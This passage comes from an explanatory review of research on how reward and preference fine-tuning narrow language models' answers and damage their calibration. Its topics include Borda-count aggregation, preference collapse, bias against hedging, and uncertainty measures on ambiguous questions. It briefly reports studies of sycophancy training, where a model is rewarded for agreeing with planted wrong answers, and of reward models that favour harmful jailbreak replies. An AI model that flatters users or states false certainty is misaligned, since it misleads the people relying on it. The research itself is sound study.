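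He illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The trained model chooses each token by looking only at the one before it. It can't see the first token when it chooses the third, so it has no general way to match them. But it can produce a valid sequence by repeating one token, as in 0, 0, 0.

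In one run, the model put 97% of its probability on the three constant sequences at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on the single sequence 0, 0, 0. With the weakest penalty, its entropy was about 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model.

Dymetman then repeated the experiment with eight random base models. At β = 0.02, the average validity was 0.996. The average total variation distance from the filtered model was 0.70, meaning that on average 70% of the probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The closest policy he found within the same limited family had an average distance of 0.36.

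The limited model could therefore have stayed much closer to the target, but only by giving more invalid answers. A policy chosen to minimize a different measure, the KL divergence from the filtered model to the policy, gave valid answers only 43% of the time. The collapsed policy is much better for a user who needs one valid answer.

It is also unclear how far the toy model's limitation carries over to language models, which can use all the earlier text. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checks, no model writing one token at a time can match the filtered model. Choosing between two short population figures, or between 1 and 2, is not such a case.

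But the path training takes can cause collapse even without this limitation. Dymetman gave the trained model access to both earlier tokens, so it could represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed when the penalty was weak. Strong early pressure towards validity concentrated the model's probability before the penalty had much effect. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that lowering β gradually would help.

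### The direction of the divergence

Several researchers blame the form of the KL penalty rather than its strength. Maximizing reward with the usual penalty is equivalent to minimizing the *reverse* KL divergence from the policy to the optimum. Reverse KL heavily penalizes a policy for giving answers that are very unlikely under the optimum, but only lightly for leaving out likely ones. *Forward* KL swaps the two distributions and heavily penalizes omissions.

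*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) argues that reverse KL makes GRPO concentrate on the first good solution it finds, and that GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model does not prevent this. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2026) also attributes the loss of diversity to reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. They show that when a model is flexible enough to match the optimal distribution exactly, minimizing forward or reverse KL leads to the same distribution, so the shape of that distribution matters more than the choice of divergence.

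The two positions are compatible if they describe different models. Dymetman's limited model cannot match its target, so it must lose either validity or coverage, and the direction of the divergence determines which one. For a flexible model that reaches its optimum, the rewards, the base model and β determine the result.

Part of Li and colleagues' argument also depends on the rewards being unequal. They reason that training without an entropy bonus targets only the response with the highest reward. When many responses tie for the highest reward, as with a right-or-wrong check, there is no single target. Their tests used optimization problems such as route planning, where solutions differ in quality. A method that approximates forward KL had an average quality score of 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. This is indirect evidence about diversity, because the score measures how good the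 solutions are, not how many different ones the model can produce.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that changing the penalty itself to forward KL gives a different optimum, but this optimum still never promotes a rare right answer over a common one with the same reward. In contrast, *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) proposes a forward KL penalty as part of a method to help models explore beyond the base model's usual answers.

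### Losses measured in training

A common way to detect lost variety is to compare pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. In the Georgia example, a base model that splits its answers 60–40 has a pass@10 of over 99%, while a trained model that always answers for the state stays at 60%.

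Studies of verifiable-reward training report this pattern. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that pass@k often falls even though single-answer accuracy improves, and that the model often loses skills it had before as well. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* reports that trained models' advantage over their base models often shrinks or vanishes as the number of samples grows. Dymetman cites work from 2025 and 2026 in which the trained model's coverage sometimes falls below the base model's.

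With hundreds of attempts, a base model can reach some correct final answers through faulty reasoning or luck. Training may remove those answers too, so pass@k can fall without the model losing a valid way of solving the problem.

The effect was milder in one test with a learned reward model. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with GRPO, diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while diversity of wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The average number of distinct kinds of response barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96.

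Accuracy itself can collapse in longer training. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) tested five common training methods on Qwen and Phi models. With all five, accuracy on AIME 2026 competition problems improved for a time and then dropped abruptly. Two of the methods penalized moving away from a reference distribution.

Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of distinct strategies, which they define as groups of responses that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. They prove that, under their assumptions, training concentrates on one strategy with high probability, and that good accuracy across varied problems requires more than a minimum number of strategies. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent concentration when the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β. For example, if the base model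 uses two strategies equally often, the penalized optimum uses the better one 99% of the time once its lead in reward is about 4.6 times β.

A sudden drop in accuracy could have other causes, such as numerical instability. But when Huang and colleagues prompted the model with several solution methods for each problem during training and penalized uneven progress among them, accuracy remained stable in the same test. This supports their explanation, although the intervention changed the prompts as well as the balance between strategies.

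## One reward learned from people who want different things

So far, each answer to the Georgia question has had a known reward. In preference training, a reward model learns the rewards from people's comparisons. Its input is just the prompt and a response, which don't show which Georgia a rater had in mind. The prompt is therefore an aliased input for the reward model too, and the reward model learns a score for each response that blends the judgements of people who wanted different things.

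### What the reward model cannot see

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what they were trying to judge, or a passing lapse of judgement.

In one example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts the students who need the money.

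Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a real dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. In half of its comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful reply above a safe one in 3.7% of cases, the model trained on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the combined model in 25.1%. But the model trained on harmlessness alone did no better than chance at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts.

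### How comparisons add up

The standard preference model gives each response a single score, which suits data from one person whose judgement is noisy. Developers still fit one score per response when raters disagree.

Suppose raters compare every pair of responses equally often. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a response's score is proportional to the difference between its observed and predicted win rates, added up over all its rivals. At the best fit this slope is zero, so for every response a

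Σ_b 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)) = Σ_b (share of raters who prefer a to b)

The left side is larger for responses with higher scores, so the scores must rank responses by their total win rates. This total is called the *Borda count*, after a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference training always ranks responses by Borda count when context is hidden.

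The Georgia question has three possible replies: the state's figure, the country's figure, or both figures with labels. Suppose 60% of raters mean the state and rank the replies, from best to worst, as state, both, country. The other 40% mean the country and rank them country, both, state. Each rater values the figure they want at 1, the labelled pair at 0.9 and the wrong figure at 0.

| Reply | Wins against state | Wins against both | Wins against country | Total | Average value |
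|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Both | 40% | – | 60% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Country | 40% | 40% | – | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The labelled pair is best on average by a wide margin, but the state's figure gets the highest score. The fitted scores are about 0.27 for the state's figure, 0 for the pair and −0.27 for the third option. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the best policy multiplies the base model's odds of giving the state's figure rather than the pair by about 15.

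### When a compromise wins

Borda count does not always rank the majority's favourite first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three people rank colours blue, red, green and two rank them red, green, blue. Red wins 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first although most people like blue best.

The result can also depend on which other responses the raters see. Suppose they also see a fourth reply to the Georgia question, "It depends which Georgia you mean", which gives no figures, and everyone finds it worse than the labelled pair but better than the wrong figure. The pair beats it 100% of the time and the state's figure beats it only 60% of the time, which brings their totals to 2.0 and 1.8. The pair now wins, although no rater has changed their preferences among the original three replies.

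Raters can exploit this rule too. In the original three-reply example, the 40% who mean the country could pretend to like the labelled pair best. The pair's total would rise to 1.4, above the 1.2 for the state's figure, and these raters would get a reply worth 0.9 to them instead of 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that such incentives to misreport are a known weakness of Borda count.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) confirm the link to Borda count and measure the *distortion* of preference training, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value that training achieves. In their model, users choose noisily, and k sets how reliably they pick the response they value more. The distortion is at least about k when there is no limit on KL divergence. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in k, and it is unbounded if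 developers pair up responses unfavourably enough.

An alternative, Nash learning, looks for a policy that no other policy beats in direct comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is about k/2 in all these settings, which is the best possible guarantee. But a better worst-case guarantee may not improve the result in a particular case. The state's figure beats every other Georgia reply by 60% to 40%, so a policy trained with Nash learning would always give it, even when the options include the fourth reply that makes the labelled pair win under Borda count.

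### Losing the strength of a preference

The 60% who prefer the state's figure to the labelled pair lose only 0.1 if they get the pair, while the other 40% lose 0.9 if they get the state's figure. A comparison from either group counts as one vote, regardless of how much the person would lose.

If everyone valued the pair at 0.5 instead of 0.9, their rankings would be the same, but the state's figure would have the highest average value. No algorithm can distinguish these two populations using only their rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result that holds even with unlimited comparisons. They also show that the learned ranking matches the average values if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response. The Georgia replies violate this condition because the value of a single figure varies between 0 and 1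 across users, while the value of the pair stays the same.

Inconsistent choices can restore some of the missing information, because people who barely care may sometimes choose the pair, while people who would get the wrong figure almost never choose that figure. If raters pick their own figure over the labelled pair only 75% of the time, the pair's total rises to 1.25 and the total for the state's figure falls to 1.05. The state's figure wins only if raters choose their own figure over the pair more than 87.5% of the time.

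Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that developers can rely on this. Nearly everyone will choose a text without a spelling mistake over the same text with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the two choice rates look the same. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair.

They instead asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The raters reported that this took about 6–10% longer than choosing between responses. In the Georgia example, 60% of people would pay 0.1 to switch from the pair to the state's figure and 40% would pay 0.9 to switch the other way, so on average people value the pair 0.3 more.

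In one test, raters chose between two models that differed on three prompts. Training on payments favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83%. On ordinary held-out comparisons, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each comparison by its importance to the rater widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%, though training on choices did better on matters of style. The payments were hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum studied one developer's trade-offs between prompts, not disagreement between users.

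Siththaranjan and colleagues kept the comparisons but trained the reward model to estimate a range of values for each response. On the combined HH-RLHF data, they scored each response near the bottom of its range. This reduced how often the model preferred harmful replies from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Scoring this way could also favour the labelled pair, because its value varies less between users than the value of either figure alone.

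### Preference collapse

Some prompts have no best answer for everyone. If 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, a developer might want a model that suggests coffee 60% of the time. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that standard training does not produce this split, even with a perfect reward model. They call the extreme case, in which the minority's choice virtually disappears, *preference collapse*.

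One cause is the base model's initial probabilities. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy's probabilities are the base model's multiplied by the share of raters who prefer each answer, then rescaled to sum to 1. If the base model suggests coffee 90% of the time, the tuned model does so 93% of the time, but if the base model starts at 10%, tuning raises that only to 14%, even though most raters prefer coffee.

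Weaker penalties exaggerate the majority preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the best policy raises the raters' shares to the power 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. In practice this can mean the 10th or 100th power. If the base model gives two answers equal probability and β = 0.1, a 60–40 split among raters becomes a 98–2 split in the policy's answers.

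Xiao and colleagues looked for a bonus R(p), depending only on a response's probability p, that would make the policy match the raters. Under the standard preference model, matching means that each reward equals ln p plus a constant. At the optimum, r + R(p) + pR′(p) must be the same for every response, so the derivative of pR(p) must equal −ln p plus a constant. Integrating gives

R(p) = −ln p + C₁ + C₂/p

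The two constants don't affect which policy is best. Dropping them leaves an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no KL penalty.

In practice, this bonus also rewarded gibberish. OPT-1.3B, a small model, produced unnatural text with a perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of over 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to responses that were likely enough under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. On pairs of responses, the mismatch between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

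In the Llama run that reached 1.57, the closer match came with less varied text. Entropy was 0.79, compared with 1.05 after standard training, and responses were more than twice as long.

Matching is also the wrong target for many questions. Xiao and colleagues intend it only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion. With the three Georgia replies, matching would give the labelled pair about a third of the time, for an average value of 0.65, which is slightly better than always giving the state's figure but well below the 0.9 from always giving the pair.

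### A preference for familiar text

When two responses earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the base model's ratio between them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that equally good responses often earn different rewards because raters like familiar text. They call this preference *typicality bias*.

They model the reward as true quality plus α ln q, where q is the base model's probability for the response. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

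p ∝ q^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

If α is positive, training sharpens the base model's distribution even among equally good responses. With α = β, a base model that tells two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time will tell them 69% and 31% of the time after training.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, and the researchers checked whether raters found the one that was more probable under a base model more helpful. The estimated strength of the bias, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When the difference in probability between the two responses went from one standard deviation below average to one above, a response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

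Matching on correctness does not rule out other explanations, since people may prefer predictable text because it is clearer. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an α of 0.0057 in the formula. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06 rather than 6.7, so the predicted sharpening is much milder unless the penalty is very weak.

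Later work finds a similar pattern when language models are the judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges favour responses from their own model family, and that accounting for how predictable the judge finds the text reduces this effect by 61%. The paper leaves open whether predictability is the cause. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable while barely increasing its preference for predictable text when it acts as a judge.

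*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some tuned models are more diverse than the data they should match, depending on the model and dataset. However, its experiments concern fine-tuning on examples, and it acknowledges that preference training tends to reduce diversity.

### Do raters reward hedged answers?

If raters dislike hedges, preference training will discourage a model from admitting that a question is unclear. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted expressions of uncertainty in several public preference datasets. These appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose uncertain text 9% less often than plain text. They also chose plain text slightly more often than emphatically certain text.

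This difference is small, and hedged responses may also have been wrong more often. A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much stronger bias against hedging. When Zhou and colleagues had it score the openings of answers about capital cities, plain statements averaged 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise unchanged answers. All five reward models they tested, including the leading one on a standard benchmark, preferred wrong answers without the phrase to wrong answers with it. Adding the phrase to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%.

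Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without new ratings. They found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. The corrected models preferred hedged answers on questions where they could not pick out the correct answer, and plain answers on the rest.

Developers could instruct raters to reward hedges when they are justified. In the Georgia example, the labelled pair would overtake the state's figure if more than one rater in eight ranked it first, as instructed. But raters who think only of the US state may not notice that the question is ambiguous, and may see the second figure as clutter.

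Direct evidence on such instructions is scarce. Zhou and colleagues recommend training raters to recognize their bias against uncertainty, but did not test this. Raters for HH-RLHF, one of the datasets they examined, were told to prefer helpful and honest responses, so a general request for honesty may not be enough to correct this bias. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that people often interpret the same question differently or make up an opinion on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

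Instructions could also overcorrect. The developers of several newer reward models had tried to remove a preference for long answers, but Fein and colleagues found that these models penalized length so much that they sometimes chose short wrong answers over long correct ones. A blanket instruction to reward hedges could similarly produce a model that hedges without reason.

Better evidence that people can use hedges well comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), in which 210 people judged messages about moves in a puzzle. With generic messages, they rated the moves 77.6 out of 100 for correctness and accepted 78.3% of the wrong ones. With hedged messages, the rating fell to 56.1 and they accepted only 36.4% of the wrong moves. Only 36% of piece placements in these puzzles were correct, so the lower rating was also more accurate.

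Feedback seems to help as well. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game in which they gained a point for relying on an AI's answer when it was right, lost a point when it was wrong, and scored zero if they looked the answer up instead. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers and players learned the result after each round, they soon relied on 99% of its confident answers and about 1% of its hedged ones. Raters who learn whether an answer was right may therefore judge hedges more fairly than raters who go by first impressions, though neither experiment trained a model on such ratings.

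## Calibration measured before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning for reward pushes a model towards giving the same answer to a question each time, whether or not it is right. Its token probabilities and the agreement among its samples should therefore overstate its accuracy after fine-tuning. The confidence it states in words is a separate output and might not change in the same way. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by measuring calibration before and after fine-tuning and by comparing different measures of confidence in the same model.

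### Two results from 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that follows training on text prediction. OpenAI gave the model questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, and recorded the probability assigned to each of the letters A, B, C and D. OpenAI then sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the answers in each bin were right. The base model was highly calibrated, but calibration on the same questions was significantly worse after post-training.

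The same post-training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so a model can become more truthful while becoming less calibrated. OpenAI's post-training combined preference training with other rewards, and the plots don't show which part caused the drop in calibration.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether stated confidence holds up better. They gave five preference-trained chat models 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Many of these models did not reveal their token probabilities, so the researchers drew ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. They compared this with the probability a model wrote when asked for its best guess, or for its four best guesses with a probability for each.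 These are the calibration errors (ECE) on the science questions:

| Model | Agreement among ten samples | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated for three of the five models when they gave one guess, and for all five, by a wide margin, when they gave four. Listing alternatives seems to stop a model from treating its top answer as the only candidate.

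Confidence with a lower calibration error was not always better at picking out mistakes. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they discarded the least confident ones. On trivia, Claude 1 scored 0.915 on this test using agreement among samples but only 0.839 using the confidence it stated for a single guess, although the stated confidence was closer to the model's accuracy on average.

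*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested agents on longer tasks. Before training, the entropy of an agent's tokens predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three test environments. Training on actual outcomes reversed this. But in two of the environments, a predictor that used only the number of steps and the length of the output did at least as well as the trained confidence. After the researchers adjusted for those two factors, the trained confidence had an AUROC of 63% to 81%, while the untrained confidence was close to chance.

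### Why base models are calibrated

A base model learns by minimizing its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose that on many similar questions it gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, but the first is right only 60% of the time. Its loss is 0.696. If it lowered its confidence in the first answer to 60%, the loss would fall to 0.673.

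Text prediction pulls the probability of the most likely answer down towards that answer's accuracy. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one instead pushes the probability up to 100%, because always giving the most likely answer earns the most, as with the Georgia question.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. A model can correct its overconfidence only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. They therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they reason step by step, because the model often can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. They also saw no reason to expect calibration after training for reward.

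They tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, drawing 50 answers per question and grouping those with the same meaning. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained only to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated. The third, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), was significantly miscalibrated. DPO fits a model to people's comparisons of responses without a separate reward model. This suggests that preference training harms calibration more than fine-tuning in general does, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

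Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on grade-school mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual samples were wrong, so the agreement among samples understated the accuracy of the most common answer. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on harder ones.

### Rewards for correct answers

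In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, using verifiable rewards. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so it became almost equally confident in all its answers there.

A rise in accuracy can lower ECE by itself, so Ma and colleagues also calculated the error using only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. GRPO raised this error from 0.312 to 0.362, making an already badly overconfident model somewhat more overconfident.

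Two existing methods that add a calibration term to the reward reduced this overconfidence, but gave lower accuracy than plain GRPO. Ma and colleagues explain the trade-off with a proof that assumes each response has a fixed confidence, and that correct responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Under these assumptions, making correct responses more likely also raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, a calibration update pushes average confidence down, which works against the accuracy update.

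For example, suppose a model gives a right response with confidence 0.9 half the time and a wrong one with confidence 0.7 the other half. Its average confidence is 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.5. Shifting ten percentage points of probability to the right response raises average confidence to 0.82. Because the confidence of each response is fixed, the model can lower the average only by giving the wrong response more often.

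But the proof treats the model's current accuracy as a fixed target, and both updates change it. In this example, the accuracy update shifts ten points to the right response, which raises accuracy to 0.6 and shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.30 to 0.22. The update meant to improve calibration shifts ten points to the wrong response and widens the gap to 0.38.

The conflict also need not arise if the model can keep its answer and change only the confidence it states afterwards. Ma and colleagues' method relies on this, rewarding the answer and the stated confidence separately. Across five mathematics tests, the method matched GRPO's accuracy and had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model.

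### A weak result for sycophancy

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding a model for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, damages its calibration. The training prompts contained a planted wrong answer. Qwen3-8B received a reward of 1 for agreeing with it, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for using words that express certainty. As a control, Sahoo fine-tuned another copy on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. All versions then answered the same 1,000 MMLU questions, and Sahoo measured confidence as the probability each version gave to the letter it chose.

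| Version | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for sycophancy | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

The error rose, as expected, but the difference is so small that it could easily be chance (p = 0.38 against the original and 0.41 against the control). Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title.

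The training may have been too weak to have a clear effect. It lasted 750 steps and included a KL penalty, and Sahoo notes that the model resisted the planted answer even before training, correcting it in two of three sampled prompts. The test also measured letter probabilities on exam questions, whereas the reward acted on the wording of replies to a mistaken user. A model could learn to write "definitely" to please people without changing its letter probabilities, and this test would not detect it.

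A simple correction changed ECE far more than the fine-tuning did. Sahoo used 200 of the questions to fit a formula that adjusts the four letter probabilities. On the other 800, the formula reduced the sycophantic model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.042 and the original model's from 0.101 to 0.060.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what a model learns when its training targets confidence directly. They gave ten small open models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, the model had to predict the probability it would assign to the right option. Training minimized the squared error of this prediction and did not use reinforcement learning.

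Before training, the models' written confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics they had not trained on. The trained confidence came from the models' internal activations rather than their text, so some of the gain may come from the change in how confidence was measured.

To find out what this confidence was tracking, Yax and colleagues compared it with accuracy and with *consistency*, which they define as

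1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it always picks the same option. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

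On held-out arithmetic questions, which closely resembled the training questions, confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On held-out medical topics, which were less like the training topics, confidence followed consistency more closely, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine.

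This failed on many of the medical questions, where the model was highly confident but reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, although its actual accuracy on many questions was lower.

Yax and colleagues suggest that the model combines two kinds of information. It can detect how concentrated its own answers are on any question, and it learns this early in training. It also learns how well it does on particular topics, much as an outside observer could, but this knowledge comes later and doesn't carry over to unfamiliar topics. The model may be unable to distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one. The experiments cover only small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models that can check their work may do better.

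### When agreement stops being a warning

Agreement among a model's samples is a useful sign of accuracy as long as its answers vary more on questions it is less likely to get right. Fine-tuning for reward weakens this relationship.

Suppose a calibrated base model answers two groups of questions, and every question has two candidate answers. In the easy group, the model gives its favourite answer 90% of the time, and that answer is right 90% of the time. In the hard group, both figures are 60%. Within each group, the model can't tell which questions have a wrong favourite answer. Someone draws ten answers to a question and trusts the answer only if all ten agree.

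Fine-tuning with a KL penalty of strength 0.05 then moves the model to the best policy under that penalty. In the hard group, the probability the model assigns to the favourite rises from 60% to 98.8%.

| Questions | Accuracy of the favourite | All ten answers agree, base model | All ten answers agree, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 35% | Almost always |
| Hard | 60% | 0.6% | 89% |

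Ten matching answers were strong evidence that a question was easy before fine-tuning, but they are almost no evidence of that afterwards. When the model has only partial information about a factual question, the agreement hides likely errors. On the Georgia question, where 40% of users mean the country, it hides that meaning.

Yax and colleagues did not test how reward training affects the confidence they trained. But a model that judges its confidence on unfamiliar questions by how consistent its answers are would probably become more confident as training made those answers more consistent, even if it learned nothing new. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues more broadly that most current uncertainty measures group a model's answers by similarity and so cannot detect an error that the model repeats consistently.

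*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence also lost variety after reinforcement learning on code. Models used only a few different values and gave the same ones to right and wrong answers, even with two methods that explicitly trained calibration, including Ma and colleagues' method.

### Do uncertainty measures work on ambiguous questions?

Uncertainty measures that do well on questions with one right answer can fall to near chance on ambiguous ones, as Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025). *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) investigates why, using 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third lacks a detail needed to answer it, and human annotators checked that no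 reading was clearly more likely than the others. For this third question, the grader counted a request for clarification as right and any direct answer as wrong.

The researchers applied 16 uncertainty measures to five models. They scored each measure by how well it identified the answers to discard, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than discarding at random. These are the average scores for five of the measures:

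| Measure | One right answer | Several valid answers | Mix of clear and ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Number of different meanings among samples | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy (spread across meanings) | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density (probability and similarity combined) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

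All 16 measures did worse on average when a question could have several answers or several meanings, but for opposite reasons in the two cases. When several answers were valid, the models spread their probability over them, so they looked uncertain even when they were right.

The models looked too certain on ambiguous questions. They almost never asked for clarification and usually answered one reading consistently. For Gemma 3 12B, uncertainty was lower on these questions than on clear questions it got wrong. Changing the warning threshold can't fix both problems, because lowering it would catch more ambiguous questions but also flag more good answers to questions like the one about the Civil War.

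*MAQA* (2024), an earlier study, seems more encouraging because ambiguous questions hurt the measures less than questions with several answers did. The newer results show a similar but smaller difference. Across all 16 measures, the average score fell by 0.18 on questions with several valid answers and by 0.16 on a mix of ambiguous and clear questions. But half the questions in that mix were clear, and a smaller fall does not mean the measures recognize ambiguity.

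Stated confidence varied most between models. On questions with one right answer, it scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the test included ambiguous questions, it was the best of the 16 measures for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B, so some models can express doubt about an unclear question even when their samples agree. The same kind of decline appeared in a smaller test of two reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. *Why Don't You Know?* tested only fine-tuned models, so it can't show how much of the false certainty came from fine-tuning.

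One remedy is to measure ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* reports that adding information about a question's ambiguity improved error prediction with every model and uncertainty measure tested, with an AUROC of up to 90.4% on trivia. One way to get this information is to generate several clarified or reworded versions of a question and compare the answers. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes such methods but calls for more efficient ones, because people asking medical questions need a quick reply.

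### Chatbots in public use

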